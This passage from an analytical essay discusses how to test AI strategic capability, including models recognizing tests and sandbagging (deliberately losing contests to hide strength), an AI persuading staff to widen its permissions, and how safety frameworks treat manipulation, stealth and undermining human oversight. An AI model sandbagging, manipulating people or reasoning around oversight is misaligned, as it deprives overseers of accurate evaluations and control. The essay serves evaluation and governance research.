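A model may also recognize a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it ran the vending machine, and some models might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Contests of strategy are especially vulnerable to sandbagging because hiding one's strength is often good strategy. An AI that could win 80 percent of its contests would win only half if it threw three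 in eight of those it could have won, and the deliberate losses would be hard to distinguish from bad luck.

Testers can make sandbagging harder by training a copy of the model specifically to win the exercise, or by checking whether the model does better when it has less reason to suspect a test. They can also use evidence from outside tests, as Google DeepMind already does for AI research, where it may consider how much AI has sped up its own work. A company could similarly track how its AI performs in real negotiations. None of these methods is foolproof, so a win is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a loss is.

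### What testers can't ethically do

Any ethical test of strategic capability leaves out some tactics that might work. An unscrupulous strategist might blackmail an official or spread lies about a rival's family, but researchers could not ethically let an AI do either to a real person.

Google DeepMind (2026) used an acceptable design for testing milder forms of manipulation. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such explicit instructions, or a comparison condition with no AI. They measured people's attitudes before and after, measured their behavior, and debriefed them at the end. They also separated efficacy (how well manipulation works) from propensity (how often a model tries it). A test of strategy needs the same separation, because an AI that never lies may be as skilled at deception as one that does.

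Another partial solution is to adapt the fake phishing emails that many companies send their own staff to see who clicks. A ministry could authorize an AI to make similar approaches to officials who had agreed in general terms to occasional tests. These officials would be less alert than players in an exercise who know that an opponent is after them. But the ministry would still have to rule out threats and anything that could damage a career, and assure officials who reported an approach that they had been right to do so.

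### What the official thresholds cover

None of the main safety frameworks sets a threshold for strategic capability as a whole, though each covers parts of it. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs, came closer than the current one. It tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

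OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, including through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It made long-range autonomy and sandbagging research categories, meaning it studies them but doesn't yet think they meet its criteria for tracking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to dropping persuasion and argued more generally that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed to fail. This criticism applies especially to strategy, because nobody can list the moves in advance.

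OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the existing version on September 1, and no finished replacement had appeared by early December. On November 30, the company's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Enforcing such a limit would require a way to compare their capabilities, and a measured handicap is one candidate.

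Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction on persuasion. It introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 17, 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still labels the level "exploratory". A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The company recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

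The 2026 version also has a lower-level threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if Google DeepMind can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could reason its way around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. The threshold covers an important part of strategy, but not gaining money or winning allies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, criticizes the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

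Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for persuasion or strategy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version listed on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that is moderately capable of pursuing goals and of subterfuge. This threshold is unusual because it depends on how an AI is deployed as well as what it can do, so the same model could cross it in one job and not in another.

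Anthropic's fourth threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. For now the company tests only how well its models do AI research, partly because this is easier to assess than research in the other fields. A system could therefore become very good at dividing a coalition government without coming near any of the four thresholds.

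The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to naming strategic capability as a whole. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. It tells developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation (including of high-stakes decision-makers), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategizing among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks. But it leaves developers to define their own risk levels and doesn't require a test that combines these abilities.

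### What would change each side's mind

Researchers could test the view that superior intelligence becomes power by repeating the handicap exercise with each new generation of models. Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence could climb from very little would look much more plausible if the handicap rose from 2:1 to 10:1 and then to 100:1 while the opponents' skill stayed the same. It would look much less plausible if the handicap stayed near 2:1 while models kept improving at mathematics and programming.

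Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be stronger if people using an AI kept outperforming the same AI alone in the exercise, and weaker if the people added nothing, as eventually happened in chess. Researchers could also test the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend by giving the AI narrow permissions and watching whether it persuades staff to widen them. If it regularly persuaded trained staff, limits on access would protect less than the two hope.

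Testing Karnofsky's argument about numbers requires runs in which the model stays the same and only the number of copies or their speed changes. If ten thousand copies could overcome a much larger handicap than ten could, numbers would matter even without greater insight. If the handicap barely changed, the likely reasons would be that the copies make the same errors and have to wait for people.

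Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will hand over control voluntarily, which no contest can test. A ministry could test for this by switching off its AI systems for a week, with a backup ready, and seeing whether its staff can still set a tariff and explain it. If they can after ten years of using AI, the ministry has kept more control than Kulveit and colleagues expect. The ministry has lost control if they can't, even if none of its AI systems could beat a competent human team.
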